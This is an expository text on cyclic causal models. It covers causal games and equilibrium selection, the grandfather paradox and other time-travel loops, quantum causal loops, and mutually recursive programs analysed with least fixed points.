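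*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) places the loop among the players' decision rules instead of their acts. Its main example is a job market in which a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education, but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire them. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

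Temperament affects education and education affects hiring, so the events form no loop. But the worker's best decision rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university. To show this, Hammond and colleagues add a *mechanism* node for every variable. A decision's mechanism node contains the agent's decision rule, and any other variable's contains the parameters of its probability distribution. In this *mechanised graph*, each decision rule has an incoming arrow from every mechanism the agent takes into account when choosing it. The worker's rule and the firm's rule therefore have arrows to each other.

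A *rationality relation* lists the rules that an agent might choose, given those other mechanisms. It must list at least one rule in every case. The relation can describe best responses or a weaker standard, such as any rule within a small margin of the best. A combination of rules that satisfies every relation corresponds to a solution of a cyclic SCM. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, these combinations are the Nash equilibria. The job market has three kinds:

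| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability q | 5 |
| half of the hard workers | all graduates, and 4/5 of the others | 4 |
| everybody | all graduates, and at most 3/5 of the others | 3.5 |

The effect of an intervention now depends on whether it comes before or after the agents choose their rules. Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university after both rules are in place. The firm keeps its rule, so the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5 in the first kind of equilibrium and 3.5 in the other two. It can therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, although Hammond and colleagues list only the two endpoints. If the firm knows before choosing its rule that every worker must go, it hires all graduates, and the payoff is 3.5.

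An intervention made before the players choose their decision rules can also create an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this, a degree gives it no information about a worker's temperament. The firm then hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

Because a game can have several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers to each question, or ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. Halpern's logic of "every solution" and "some solution" works the same way. For counterfactuals, they must also decide how much to infer about the hypothetical equilibrium from the actual one. They choose to recompute all the rules whenever agents know about the intervention, even though this discards evidence about rules that the intervention could not affect.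 They also describe an alternative that keeps as many of the actual rules as possible.

In the mechanised version of Cournot's game, the two quantities have no arrows between them, and the loop connects the firms' rules. Fixing firm 1's rule at 6 leads firm 2 to produce 3, while fixing only firm 1's quantity at 6 leaves firm 2 producing 4.

### Who knows about the intervention?

In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to interventions that only some of the agents know about. They prove that every intervention is a combination of four basic ones: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable. Fixing includes replacing a distribution or a rationality relation, as well as setting a constant. The agents choose their rules in stages. Those who know least choose first, from an equilibrium of the game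 as they see it. Their rules stay fixed while further interventions take effect and the better-informed agents respond.

A subsidy of 3 per unit for firm 1 changes its best response to (15 − q₂)/2. If firm 2 does not know about the subsidy, it produces 4, and firm 1 then produces 5.5.

| Change | Does firm 2 know? | q₁ | q₂ | Firm 1's profit, excluding subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4 | 4 | 16 |
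| firm 1 must produce 6 | yes | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| firm 1 must produce 6 | no | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| subsidy of 3 per unit | yes | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| subsidy of 3 per unit | no | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 |

Mishra and colleagues also use interventions on rules to represent *commitment*, in which a leader binds itself before the game begins. In their example, the leader chooses T or B and the follower chooses L or R. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are (2, 1) for T and L, (4, 0) for T and R, (1, 0) for B and L, and (3, 2) for B and R. T always gives the leader 1 more than B, so the only equilibrium is T and L, where the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the follower does not know about the commitment, it still chooses L and the leader gets 1, although the paper lists this payoff as 2.

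The leader can do better still by committing to play T with probability 2/3, which makes the follower indifferent between L and R. The leader then expects 11/3 if the follower chooses R but 5/3 if the follower chooses L. Mishra and colleagues report 11/3, which assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Their general procedure instead picks at random when there are several equilibria. The predicted effect of an intervention can depend on which of these selection rules the modeller adopts.

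### Settable systems

An earlier paper, *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009), gives each variable two roles. Its *setting* is a value that someone imposes on it, and its *response* is the value it takes when it is free. A *partition* divides the variables into groups, and the members of a group respond together to the settings of the variables outside the group.

If each Cournot firm is its own group, setting firm 1's output to 6 gives a response of 3 for firm 2, and setting firm 2's output to 3 gives a response of 4.5 for firm 1. Both results can hold because a firm's setting need not equal its response. If the firms form one group, their joint response is the Nash equilibrium, in which each produces 4. White and Chalak therefore regard a loop in a graph of separate responses as an artefact of drawing several graphs on top of one another.

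In matching pennies, each player has a best response to any choice by the other, but no pair of choices are best responses to each other unless the players randomise. Pearl's causal model requires a unique solution, so it does not apply to this game. Settable systems do apply, which White and Chalak present as an advantage. That advantage largely disappears under the definition of Bongers and colleagues, which does not require a solution. Under their definition, do(A = heads) gives B = tails. Settable systems are still useful for distinguishing one player's reaction from a state in which all players have reacted.

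When several responses tie, White and Chalak select one, for instance the simplest, whereas causal games keep them all. In White and Chalak's settable systems, the selection rule is an *attribute*, a fixed feature that cannot be a cause.

### Intervening on the choice of equilibrium

Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, let interventions change the selection rule. Their definition of a game includes the players, actions and payoffs, what the players know, the type of equilibrium and a rule for selecting among equilibria. An intervention can fix a variable, change a payoff, change the set of players or replace the selection rule. Suppose our couple has a custom of going to the opera. Replacing it with a custom of going to boxing would change where both go, even though their payoffs and best responses stay the same.

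The selection rule plays a small part in the theory so far. The paper's version of the σ-separation theorem assumes that every strongly connected set of variables has a unique solution, so there is nothing for the rule to select. When there are several equilibria, the modeller can declare one of them and follow it as the parameters change, if it is locally the only solution. The theory does not explain why the players would reach that equilibrium.

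The framework also covers players who favour better options without always choosing the best. In a *logit* response, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. Each player's probabilities are then a function of the others', so we can use ordinary structural equations again. Dadgostari and Nazemi note that a solution always exists in a finite game and is unique when λ is small enough. In a coordination game that pays 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, for λ up to 2, the only solution is for both players to choose each option with equal probability. For λ above 2, there are three solutions, two of which approach the pure equilibria as λ grows.

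### Is an equilibrium a mechanism or a condition on beliefs?

If two firms choose at the same moment, neither quantity can influence the other. Each firm responds to a forecast of the other's quantity, so firm 2's equation is q₂ = (12 − its forecast of q₁)/2. Equilibrium also requires both forecasts to be correct, but changing q₁ does not by itself change firm 2's forecast. The same objection applies to decision rules, because firm 2 has to find out what firm 1's rule is.

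One reply is that players learn from repetition. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, interpret an intervention on a mechanism as a change that applies in every round, so the other players can adapt to it. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects only a single round, after learning has settled down. We can then test whether one rule influences another by changing the first in every round and seeing whether the second changes. On this reading, do(q₁ = 6) means that firm 1 produces 6 every year.

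The reply works for Cournot's two firms. If each responds to the other's quantity from the previous year, their distance from equilibrium halves every year. With three firms, the equations still have a unique solution, in which each produces 3, and the model is still simple. But if all three start at zero, each produces 6 the next year, then zero the year after, and keeps alternating. Only their average output over time matches the equilibrium, as in Fisher's interpretation of simultaneous equations.

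Another reply is that players can reach an equilibrium by reasoning. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) adopts this view for games in which the players are unsure of the causal model that links actions to outcomes. In Cournot's game, neither firm should produce more than 6. If both know this, each should produce at least 3. Repeating the reasoning lowers the maximum to 4.5, then raises the minimum to 3.75, and the bounds converge on 4. The firms' shared knowledge of the market and of each other's rationality is therefore a common cause of both quantities. This explains why a subsidy that both know about changes both quantities, and why firm 2 has no reason to respond to a secret change in q₁. With three firms, the reasoning cannot narrow the range beyond 0 to 6, because a firm's two rivals could together produce anything from 0 to 12, and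 every quantity from 0 to 6 is a best response to some total in that range.

A player can also learn another player's rule directly, from a public commitment, by predicting it, or by reading the other's code if both are programs. In these cases the best-response equation is easy to interpret causally, because firm 2 responds to firm 1's rule.

Mixed equilibria are harder to interpret causally. Suppose each player in matching pennies wins or loses 1, and a sponsor then raises A's prize for matching on heads to 2. B's payoffs don't change, so B is still willing to randomise only if A plays heads with probability a = 1/2. A is willing to randomise only if B plays heads with a probability b that satisfies 3b − 1 = 1 − 2b, which gives b = 2/5. The change in A's payoff therefore alters B's rule but not A's. Yet in the mechanised graph, the only route from A's payoff to B's rule passes through A's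 rule.

With structural equations, an effect could not pass through a variable that keeps the same value. It can here because B's relation allows any b when a = 1/2, and A's relation then determines which b is possible. With logit responses, A's value does change. At λ = 10, A shows heads about 51% of the time and B about 40%, so a small change in A's rule produces a large change in B's. As λ grows, A's probability returns to 1/2 while B's approaches 2/5, so the exact equilibrium no longer shows how the effect reached B.

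## Can events in the world form a closed causal loop?

Loops in markets, rows of springs and Cournot's game stand for processes that can run forward in time, such as a series of adjustments. In a closed loop of events, an event would be among its own causes. Physics doesn't clearly forbid this. In 1949, Kurt Gödel found a solution to the equations of general relativity in which a traveller can follow a path into the past. According to *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* (2025), our universe evidently does not have the structure Gödel described, but there is no evidence against wormholes, which could also lead to the past. Each event on such a path happens only once, so we could not ask where a process settles after many rounds, only whether the equations that connect the events all hold.

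### Too few histories and too many

Baumeler and Tselentis (2020), in *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention*, reduce the puzzles of time travel to two circuits. In each, a bit X enters a time machine and arrives in the past as Y, so Y = X. A gate then acts on Y and produces X.

With a NOT gate, the equations are Y = X and X = 1 − Y, which have no solution. This is the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents their own journey. In Baumeler and Tselentis's version, a robot travels back in time and dismantles its younger self.

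If the gate leaves the bit unchanged, the equations are Y = X and X = Y, which hold whether both variables are 0 or both are 1. Baumeler and Tselentis call this the *information antinomy*. In their story, someone wakes up to find a book by the bed containing the proof of a famous conjecture, and later travels back in time to leave it there. Nobody ever worked out the proof, and a book with a different proof would have been just as consistent.

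In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) describes a similar loop, in which a traveller learns from his older self how to build a time machine. Each event in the loop has a cause, but Lewis accepts that the loop as a whole has no explanation. He finds this strange but no worse than an unexplained Big Bang or the random decay of an atom. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* argues instead that the loop does have a cause, since each of its events causes all the others. Even if this is right, it doesn't answer the main question of why the loop has the values it does. In the loop Y = X, X = Y, each bit explains the value of the other whether both are 0 or both are 1.

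### What can a time traveller do?

Lewis's main example is Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather, before his father is born. Let K be 1 if Tim kills Grandfather, G be 1 if Grandfather survives to have children, and S be 1 if nothing spoils the shot. Tim exists only if Grandfather has children, so

K = G × S

G = 1 − K

If S = 1, the model is the NOT loop, which has no solution. If S = 0, the only solution is K = 0, G = 1. So Tim fails in every consistent version of the story, perhaps because a noise distracts him or he loses his nerve. Lewis sees no need for a special force that protects the past.

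It seems that Tim both can and cannot kill Grandfather. Lewis replies that "can" means "is compatible with certain facts", and that context determines which facts. Someone who has never studied Finnish can speak it in the sense that their larynx and brain allow it, but cannot speak it given their lack of training. Killing Grandfather is compatible with the facts about Tim's rifle, skill and position, which also hold for Tom, an ordinary sniper down the street waiting for Grandfather's business partner. But it is not compatible with a larger set of facts that includes Grandfather's survival. A contradiction appears only if we switch from one set to the other mid-argument.

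Wasserman (2026), in an anniversary essay also called *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, discusses an objection by Kadri Vihvelin. When we deliberate, we normally consider an action open to us only if we might succeed by trying. Tim would fail whatever he tried, so in this sense he cannot kill Grandfather, even though he faces no restraint that Tom doesn't also face. Wasserman agrees, and suggests that an agent is able to do something only if doing it is compatible with the agent's own causal history.

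Loewenstein (2022), in *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox*, raises another objection by asking how it could be unremarkable that every traveller who tries to kill their younger self fails. Suppose a trained sniper's shot goes wrong one time in ten. Among a thousand snipers like Tom, S would be 0 about a hundred times, but among a thousand like Tim it would be 0 every time, even though no arrow leads from the loop to S. Ismael, in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, describes the usual view that self-defeating loops would produce inexplicable correlations of this kind, and argues that these correlations give no reason to think time travel impossible. The correlations are not contradictory, but an SCM cannot reproduce them because it fixes the distribution of S in advance, so it has no solution in nine cases out of ten.

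To work out what would have happened if Tim had killed Grandfather, Lewis keeps the rest of the story as close to fixed as consistency allows. One possibility he mentions is that Tim would have been created out of nothing in 1920, with false memories of his childhood. The intervention do(K = 1) has a similar result. It deletes the equation that makes the killing depend on Tim's birth, which breaks the loop and leaves the single solution K = 1, G = 0 rather than a contradiction.

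### Preventing the cause after seeing the effect

In 1956, the philosopher Max Black argued that no event can cause an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) illustrates this *bilking argument* with a magician, Houdini, who predicts the result of a coin toss a minute in advance and is almost always right. After the prediction, someone could place the coin with the opposite side up or prevent the toss. Black concluded that the toss cannot cause the prediction.

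If the prediction always matches the coin, and the experimenter always makes the coin differ from the prediction, we again have the NOT loop. An experimenter who decided beforehand to place the coin heads up would not create a contradiction, because Houdini would predict heads. That would be a perfect intervention on the coin. The argument depends on a functional intervention, in which the experimenter sees the prediction and responds to it.

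The Encyclopedia gives several replies. One is that tosses may cause predictions whenever nobody interferes, just as an ordinary cause can be a cause even though someone could have prevented it. This is correct, but it doesn't cover what happens when someone does interfere. Another reply is that if the toss really causes the prediction, attempts to prevent the toss after the prediction must fail. This covers interference, but it brings back the unexplained failures in Tim's case.

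### Do chances in a loop contradict each other?

Mellor's *Real Time II* (1998) argues that backward time travel is impossible. Dowe's *Causal Loops and the Independence of Causal Facts* (2001) sets out Mellor's argument about causal loops and illustrates it with an atom near a wormhole. The atom may absorb a photon and later emit one, which can travel through the wormhole to the time of the absorption. Suppose the chance of emission is 0.6 after an absorption and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose also that the chance of absorption is 0.5 if the atom later emits a photon and 0.25 otherwise.

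If the atom absorbs a photon in 10 million of 20 million trials, there should be about 6 + 2 = 8 million emissions. But with 8 million emissions, there should be about 4 + 3 = 7 million absorptions, which contradicts the assumed 10 million. Mellor concludes that such loops are impossible.

Dowe replies that we are not free to choose the number of absorptions. If a and b are the proportions of trials with an absorption and an emission, the chances give

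b = 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.4a

a = 0.5b + 0.25(1 − b) = 0.25 + 0.25b

The only solution is a = b = 1/3. Setting a to 1/2 while keeping its equation repeats the mistake of setting the gas flame to low without deleting the old equation for the flame. In an ordinary experiment, we could control the number of absorptions by changing the supply of photons. Dowe points out that here some of the photons come from the loop.

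This reply removes the contradiction in the totals, but another remains. Suppose that among 30 million trials, 10 million have an absorption and 10 million have an emission. If 60% of the absorptions lead to an emission, 6 million trials have both. But if half of the emissions lead to an absorption, only 5 million trials have both. So the four chances cannot all match the observed frequencies, even at Dowe's solution. Mellor's argument therefore still works against loops in which these ordinary chances keep their values.

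Jäger (2025), in *Loops and the Geometry of Chance*, rejects the assumption that they keep them. To find the chances on a loop, Jäger cuts it open, applies the ordinary chances to the resulting chain, and then requires the two ends to match. If we cut Dowe's loop at an absorption, a chain that begins with an absorption also ends with one in two ways:

- with an emission in between, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
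- without an emission, which has probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1

The chance of emission after an absorption is therefore 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, instead of 0.6. The same method gives the other chances, and with these values all the frequencies agree. Absorptions and emissions each occur in 4/11 of trials.

In Jäger's main example, your sibling travels back and poisons your infant grandfather, and you follow with two antidotes. Each normally works half the time, and you give the second only if the first fails. Normally, then, the first would save him in half of cases and the second in a quarter. In the remaining quarter he would die, and neither you nor your sibling would exist. Excluding those cases raises the chance that the first antidote works to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. On Jäger's account, we can calculate how a loop changes the odds of events within it, but the account offers no mechanism that makes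 the first antidote work more often.

An earlier version of Mellor's argument used the idea that a cause makes its effect more likely. The Encyclopedia responds with a numerical model in which events A and B occur together in 70% of cases, A alone in 10%, B alone in 10%, and neither in 10%. Each event raises the probability of the other from 1/2 to 7/8, so the model has a loop by Mellor's definition. But this is weak evidence for causal loops, because whenever A makes B more likely, B also makes A more likely. *A Critique of Mellor's Argument against 'Backwards' Causation* (1991) says Mellor was wrong to use such inequalities between probabilities to determine the direction of causation.

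### Novikov's principle and Deutsch's model

The physicist Igor Novikov proposed that only self-consistent histories occur on a causal loop, and that the local laws of physics are the same there as elsewhere. Baumeler and Tselentis explain that the first claim would be trivial without the second, because we could remove any inconsistency by changing our description of the world, for instance by adding parallel universes.

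Novikov, Kip Thorne and their colleagues studied the principle using billiard balls and a wormhole. They asked whether a ball could come out of the wormhole and knock its younger self off course, so that it never went in. They found a consistent history in every case they analysed. In one such history, the older ball knocks the younger one into the wormhole. But some starting conditions allowed infinitely many consistent histories, and Novikov's principle does not determine which one occurs.

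In 1991, David Deutsch proposed a model based on quantum theory. In its classical form, a solution is a probability distribution that stays the same after one trip round the loop. If Y is 1 with probability p, a NOT gate changes this probability to 1 − p, so p must be 1/2. A deterministic loop with finitely many values always has at least one such distribution, because applying the loop's function repeatedly to any value eventually produces a repeating cycle, and an even mixture of the values in that cycle does not change.

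If the gate doesn't change the bit, every value of p is a solution. According to Baumeler and Tselentis, Deutsch's model then selects the uniform mixture of all consistent solutions, which gives p = 1/2 again.

Deutsch's solution for the NOT gate does not describe a single consistent history. A bit that arrives as 0 leaves as 1, so the bit that leaves cannot be the one that arrived. We can make sense of this if history has two branches and the bit leaves one to arrive in the other. Lewis considers a similar story, in which Tim kills Grandfather in a different branch from the one where Tim was born. The story is consistent, but Tim doesn't change the past, because Grandfather survives in the branch where Tim was born.

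Deutsch's model also treats earlier events differently from the rule that cuts a loop and keeps only the matching runs. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a NOT gate or a plain wire closes the loop. Keeping only matching runs would imply that the coin never selects the NOT gate, whereas the coin stays fair under Deutsch's model.

### When contradictions and multiple histories go together

Novikov's principle suggests a test for causal loops. If the local laws are the same on a loop as elsewhere, someone who receives a bit should be able to copy it, flip it or ignore it. Baumeler and Tselentis ask which loops remain consistent when people can do any of these.

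In their framework, each of n *parties* receives an input and produces an output. Party k can choose any function fₖ from its input iₖ to its output oₖ. The rest of the world is a fixed function ω, which computes all the inputs from all the outputs and which the parties cannot alter. A consistent history is therefore a set of inputs i with

i = ω(f(i)).

Every loop must pass through at least one party. This excludes a separate loop that would be inconsistent whatever the parties did.

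Baumeler and Tselentis prove that some choice of functions leads to no consistent history if and only if some choice leads to more than one. For a single party, suppose output x produces input a, and output y produces a different input b. If the party responds to a with y and to everything else with x, no input is consistent, because a leads to b and every other input leads to a. If the party instead responds to a with x and to everything else with y, inputs a and b are both consistent. If the output does not affect the input, there is exactly one history for every choice of function.

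The argument extends to more parties as follows:

1. Suppose no choice of functions leads to a contradiction. Then no party's output can affect its own input while the others hold their outputs fixed. Otherwise, that party could create a contradiction in the way just described.
2. Choose a function for one party and substitute it into ω. That party's input depends only on the other outputs, so we can calculate both its input and its output from them. This leaves a structure with one party fewer and the same number of histories.
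3. The smaller structure never leads to a contradiction either, because any choice of functions in it is also possible in the original. We can therefore keep removing parties until only one is left.
4. The last party's output cannot affect its input, so there is exactly one history. Since no step changed the number of histories, the original structure also has exactly one.

The proof of the other direction is the same, but starts from the assumption that no choice leads to more than one history.

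The parties must be able to respond to their inputs. If we allow only perfect interventions, the two problems can occur separately:

| Equations for two bits | No intervention | Any perfect intervention | New equation Y = 1 − X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 − Y, Y = X | no solution | one solution | two solutions |
| X = Y, Y = X | two solutions | one solution | no solution |

A perfect intervention on the NOT loop never produces more than one solution, because fixing either bit determines the other. Replacing Y = X with Y = 1 − X produces two solutions, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

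For the same reason, a model with exactly one solution under every perfect intervention may fail this test. Halpern's model X = Y, Y = −X, over the values −1, 0 and 1, is an example. If the person who sets Y starts copying X instead of negating it, the model has three solutions.

### A loop that no party can break

With a single party, only a constant ω passes the test, so the party has no influence on its own past. With three parties, a genuine loop can pass. Let each party receive one bit and send one bit, with

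i₁ = o₃ and not o₂

i₂ = o₁ and not o₃

i₃ = o₂ and not o₁

The first equation means that i₁ is 1 if o₃ = 1 and o₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise. Each party can choose one of four functions: always send 0, always send 1, copy the input or flip it. There are therefore 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

To check them all, we start from the fact that no two inputs can both be 1. For example, i₁ = 1 requires o₃ = 1, while i₂ = 1 requires o₃ = 0. So the only possible sets of inputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let aₖ be what party k sends when it receives 0.

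The inputs (1, 0, 0) are consistent if a₃ = 1 and a₂ = 0, because parties 2 and 3 both receive 0. What party 1 sends doesn't matter, since o₃ = 1 and o₂ = 0 already make the other two inputs 0. The remaining cases work the same way:

| Replies to input 0: (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Only consistent inputs | Combinations of functions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 16 |
| (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 16 |
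| (1, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 16 |
| (0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 16 |

Each of the eight possible sets of replies to 0 appears in exactly one row. For each set, the parties can choose their replies to 1 in eight ways, and these choices do not affect the result. All 64 combinations therefore have exactly one consistent history.

The structure is still cyclic because every party's input depends on what the other two send. In any acyclic arrangement, at least one party comes first, and the others cannot affect its input. If party 3 sends 0, then i₁ = 0 and i₂ = o₁, so party 1 can send a message to party 2 but cannot receive one from it. If party 3 sends 1, then i₂ = 0 and i₁ is the opposite of o₂, so only party 2 can send a message to party 1. By symmetry, each party controls the direction of influence between the other two. No party can use this to send a message back to itself.

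If all three parties copy their inputs, these are Halpern's equations for a simple model that no ordering of possible worlds can represent. Baumeler and Tselentis call functions such as ω *process functions*, and conclude that neither paradox can rule out cyclic causal structures in general. The bilking argument rules out a loop in which one party can affect its own input, if that party is completely free to respond, but it doesn't rule out the three-party loop. The three-party loop is therefore logically possible, but this doesn't show how to build one or whether any real spacetime contains one.

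### Quantum loops

Process functions are the classical, deterministic case of the *process-matrix framework*, which Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner introduced in 2012. The framework assumes that each party can perform any ordinary quantum operation, but not that the parties act in a definite order. Baumeler and Tselentis leave open whether their theorem extends to quantum systems. If two operations lead to different consistent states, a party might perform a superposition of both. The state on the loop could then become entangled with the choice of operation, so we could no longer describe that state separately and count solutions.

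*Cyclic quantum causal modelling with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) covers a wider class of loops than earlier quantum models with cycles. Those models were limited to valid processes, which remain consistent whatever operations the parties perform. The 2025 framework includes every consistent cyclic model of finite-dimensional quantum systems, even if different operations would make the model inconsistent.

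Ferradini and colleagues replace arrows in the loop with quantum teleportation. Two people, Alice and Bob, share a pair of entangled particles, and Alice measures hers together with the particle whose state she wants to send. For one of the possible results, Bob's particle is already in that state, so he doesn't need to correct it. If we keep only the runs with that result, the procedure has the same effect as an arrow from Alice to Bob. This is the quantum version of cutting a classical loop and keeping the matching runs. They prove that the probabilities do not depend on which arrows they cut or which form of teleportation they use, and that p-separation remains sound and complete for quantum models.

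In 2022, V. Vilasini and Roger Colbeck showed that forbidding signals faster than light is not enough by itself to exclude loops from ordinary spacetime, without wormholes, if space has only one dimension. This is because one event can influence others without sending a detectable signal to any one of them. Suppose events A and C each produce a bit that looks like a fair coin flip, and a third event, B, determines whether the two bits agree. Someone who sees only one of the bits learns nothing about B.

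To detect B's influence, an observer has to compare the bits. In one dimension of space, light from A and C first meets at a single point, and the bits can be compared only at that point or in its future. If B happens at that point, it can influence whether the earlier bits agree without sending a signal outside its own future. A and C can also influence B in the ordinary way, which closes the loop. In two or more dimensions, light from A and C first meets at many points, and none of these points has all the others in its future. If B happened at one of them, an observer at another could detect its influence outside B's future, so this construction fails. Even in one dimension, each bit must look perfectly random on its own, because if B changed the odds of either bit even slightly, someone could use that change to send a message into the past.

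## Do mutually recursive programs define a cyclic causal model?

Two programs can depend on each other, but each call from one to the other is a new event, and the calls happen in order. On a closed loop in time, by contrast, each event happens only once. Suppose program f calls program g and returns its output, and g does the same with f. Written as equations, this is f = g and g = f, which has two solutions over the values true and false. But running f produces no output, because f and g keep calling each other until the computer runs out of memory.

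Other pairs of programs behave the same way, however many solutions their equations have:

| Equations | Solutions | Running f | Running f if g always returns true (or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = g, g = f | both true, or both false | never returns | returns true |
| f = not g, g = f | none | never returns | returns false |
| f = g, g = −f, over −1, 0 and 1 | f = g = 0 | never returns | returns 1 |

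The last pair is Halpern's model X = Y, Y = −X, which has exactly one solution under every perfect intervention. So even a simple model can fail to describe what the programs do. The same can happen with a single program. The equation x = 0.5x + e has the solution x = 2e, which we can find by moving x to one side. But a program that calls itself, halves the result and adds e never returns, because the computer carries out the calls rather than solving the equation.

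The equations and the programs do agree once someone overrides g, because f then no longer waits for itself.

### A value for "no output"

Computer scientists usually handle such programs by adding a value, written ⊥ and pronounced "bottom", for a program that never returns. They treat ⊥ as less defined than true and false, and neither of those as less defined than the other. A function is *monotone* if making its inputs more defined never changes an output that was already true or false. For example, "not" is monotone if not ⊥ = ⊥.

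To find the outputs, we set every program's output to ⊥ and apply the equations repeatedly. For the equations h = true, g = h and f = not g, the first round makes h true, the second makes g true and the third makes f false. For f = g and g = f, nothing changes, so both outputs stay at ⊥. This result is the *least fixed point*, the least defined solution of the equations.

With n programs and monotone functions, the calculation stops after at most n rounds that change anything, because a round can replace ⊥ with a value but can never change a value already assigned. Every other solution is at least as defined as the result, because every solution is at least as defined as the starting point and monotonicity preserves this in each round. Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009), in *CP-logic*, state the general theorem for *complete lattices*, orders in which every non-empty set has a least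 upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The order used here is not a lattice, since nothing lies above both true and false, but the argument for finitely many programs does not need one.

With ⊥ included, the equations f = g and g = f have three solutions, and in the least one neither program returns. The equations f = not g and g = f now have a solution too, with both outputs equal to ⊥.

A least fixed point also exists after every perfect intervention, because constants are monotone. One still exists if we replace g with any other program, whereas a functional intervention on a simple SCM can remove its only solution.

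The restriction to monotone functions excludes only functions that no program can compute. For example, suppose a program g is defined to return true if g never returns, and to run forever if g does return. This definition has no solution, because g = ⊥ implies g = true, and g = true implies g = ⊥. To behave like this, g would have to detect that a program will never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general.

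Least fixed points give exactly one outcome for every intervention, but they do not follow the logic of simple SCMs. Reversibility fails for f = g, g = f, because setting either program to true makes the other true, but neither is true without an intervention. Composition still holds, because fixing a program at the output it already has changes nothing. The calculation then starts with one of its final values in place, so at every step it is at least as far along as the original calculation, and it never goes beyond the original result.

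### One variable for each call

We can also treat every call as a separate variable. Running f then gives f₀ = g₁, g₁ = f₂, f₂ = g₃, and so on, or xₙ = xₙ₊₁ in general. No variable depends on itself, so the graph is an infinite acyclic chain. A finite acyclic model always has a variable from which we can start the calculation, but here every call depends on the next. Like the loop, the chain has two solutions, all true and all false.

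The cyclic equations f = not g, g = f have no solution, but unrolling the calls gives the chain f₀ = not g₁, g₁ = f₂, f₂ = not g₃, …, which has two. One begins true, false, false, true, true, and the other has the opposite values. In both, f returns true on some calls and false on others, which is impossible for a program without memory, inputs or randomness. If we require every call to f to return the same value, and likewise for g, we recover the cyclic equations.

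Some chains have no solution either. If a program returns its own output plus one, the chain is xₙ = xₙ₊₁ + 1. Over the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, this has no solution because x₀ would have to be larger than every number. In 1993, the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an example that needs only the values true and false, where xₙ is true exactly if every later x is false. If some xₙ were true, xₙ₊₁ and every x after it would be false. But xₙ₊₁ would then also have to be true, because every x after it is false. So no x can be true. But if every x is false, x₀ has to be true, so the chain has no solution.

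Each variable in Yablo's sequence has infinitely many inputs. An acyclic chain has at least one solution if every call makes only finitely many further calls and has finitely many possible outputs. We can solve any finite number of the equations by choosing any outputs for the deepest calls, and the compactness theorem of logic then guarantees a solution to all of them together.

Intervening on finitely many variables cannot give Yablo's sequence a solution, because the variables after the last one fixed form another sequence of the same kind. Setting every variable after x₅ to false does give a solution, in which x₅ is true and x₀ to x₄ are false. If we instead add ⊥ as a value, all these chains have a least solution, in which no call returns.

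Banning cycles is therefore too weak a condition for models with infinitely many variables. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) singles out programs that have a solution under every intervention and whose causal influence is *well-founded*, meaning that tracing causes back from any variable ends after finitely many steps. Halpern and Peters likewise had to strengthen the acyclicity axiom.

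An unending chain causes no such difficulty if it has a first step. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* simulates a race in which a tortoise starts one unit ahead of the hare and advances one unit per step. At each step the hare stays where it is with probability 3/4, and otherwise jumps between one and seven units. Each animal's position at each step has its own variable, and we can calculate the positions in order from the start. Setting the hare's position after the first step to 1 lowers the probability that it has caught up by the second step from about 36% to 21%.

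The hare is certain to catch up eventually, but if the tortoise were even slightly faster, the race might never end. Icard represents this possibility by letting the probabilities of a program's outputs add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the program never halts, so he doesn't need an extra output value for non-halting.

### Overriding one call or every call

"Set the output of g to true" is ambiguous. It could mean rewriting g so that every call returns true, or using a debugger to change what a single call returns. In the pair f = not g, g = f, rewriting g makes f return false. But if we start with the call f₀ and override only g₃, the call three levels down, then f₂ is false, g₁ is false and f₀ is true. This is the opposite of what f returns when g is rewritten, and g₁ returns false even though the intervention was meant to set g to true.

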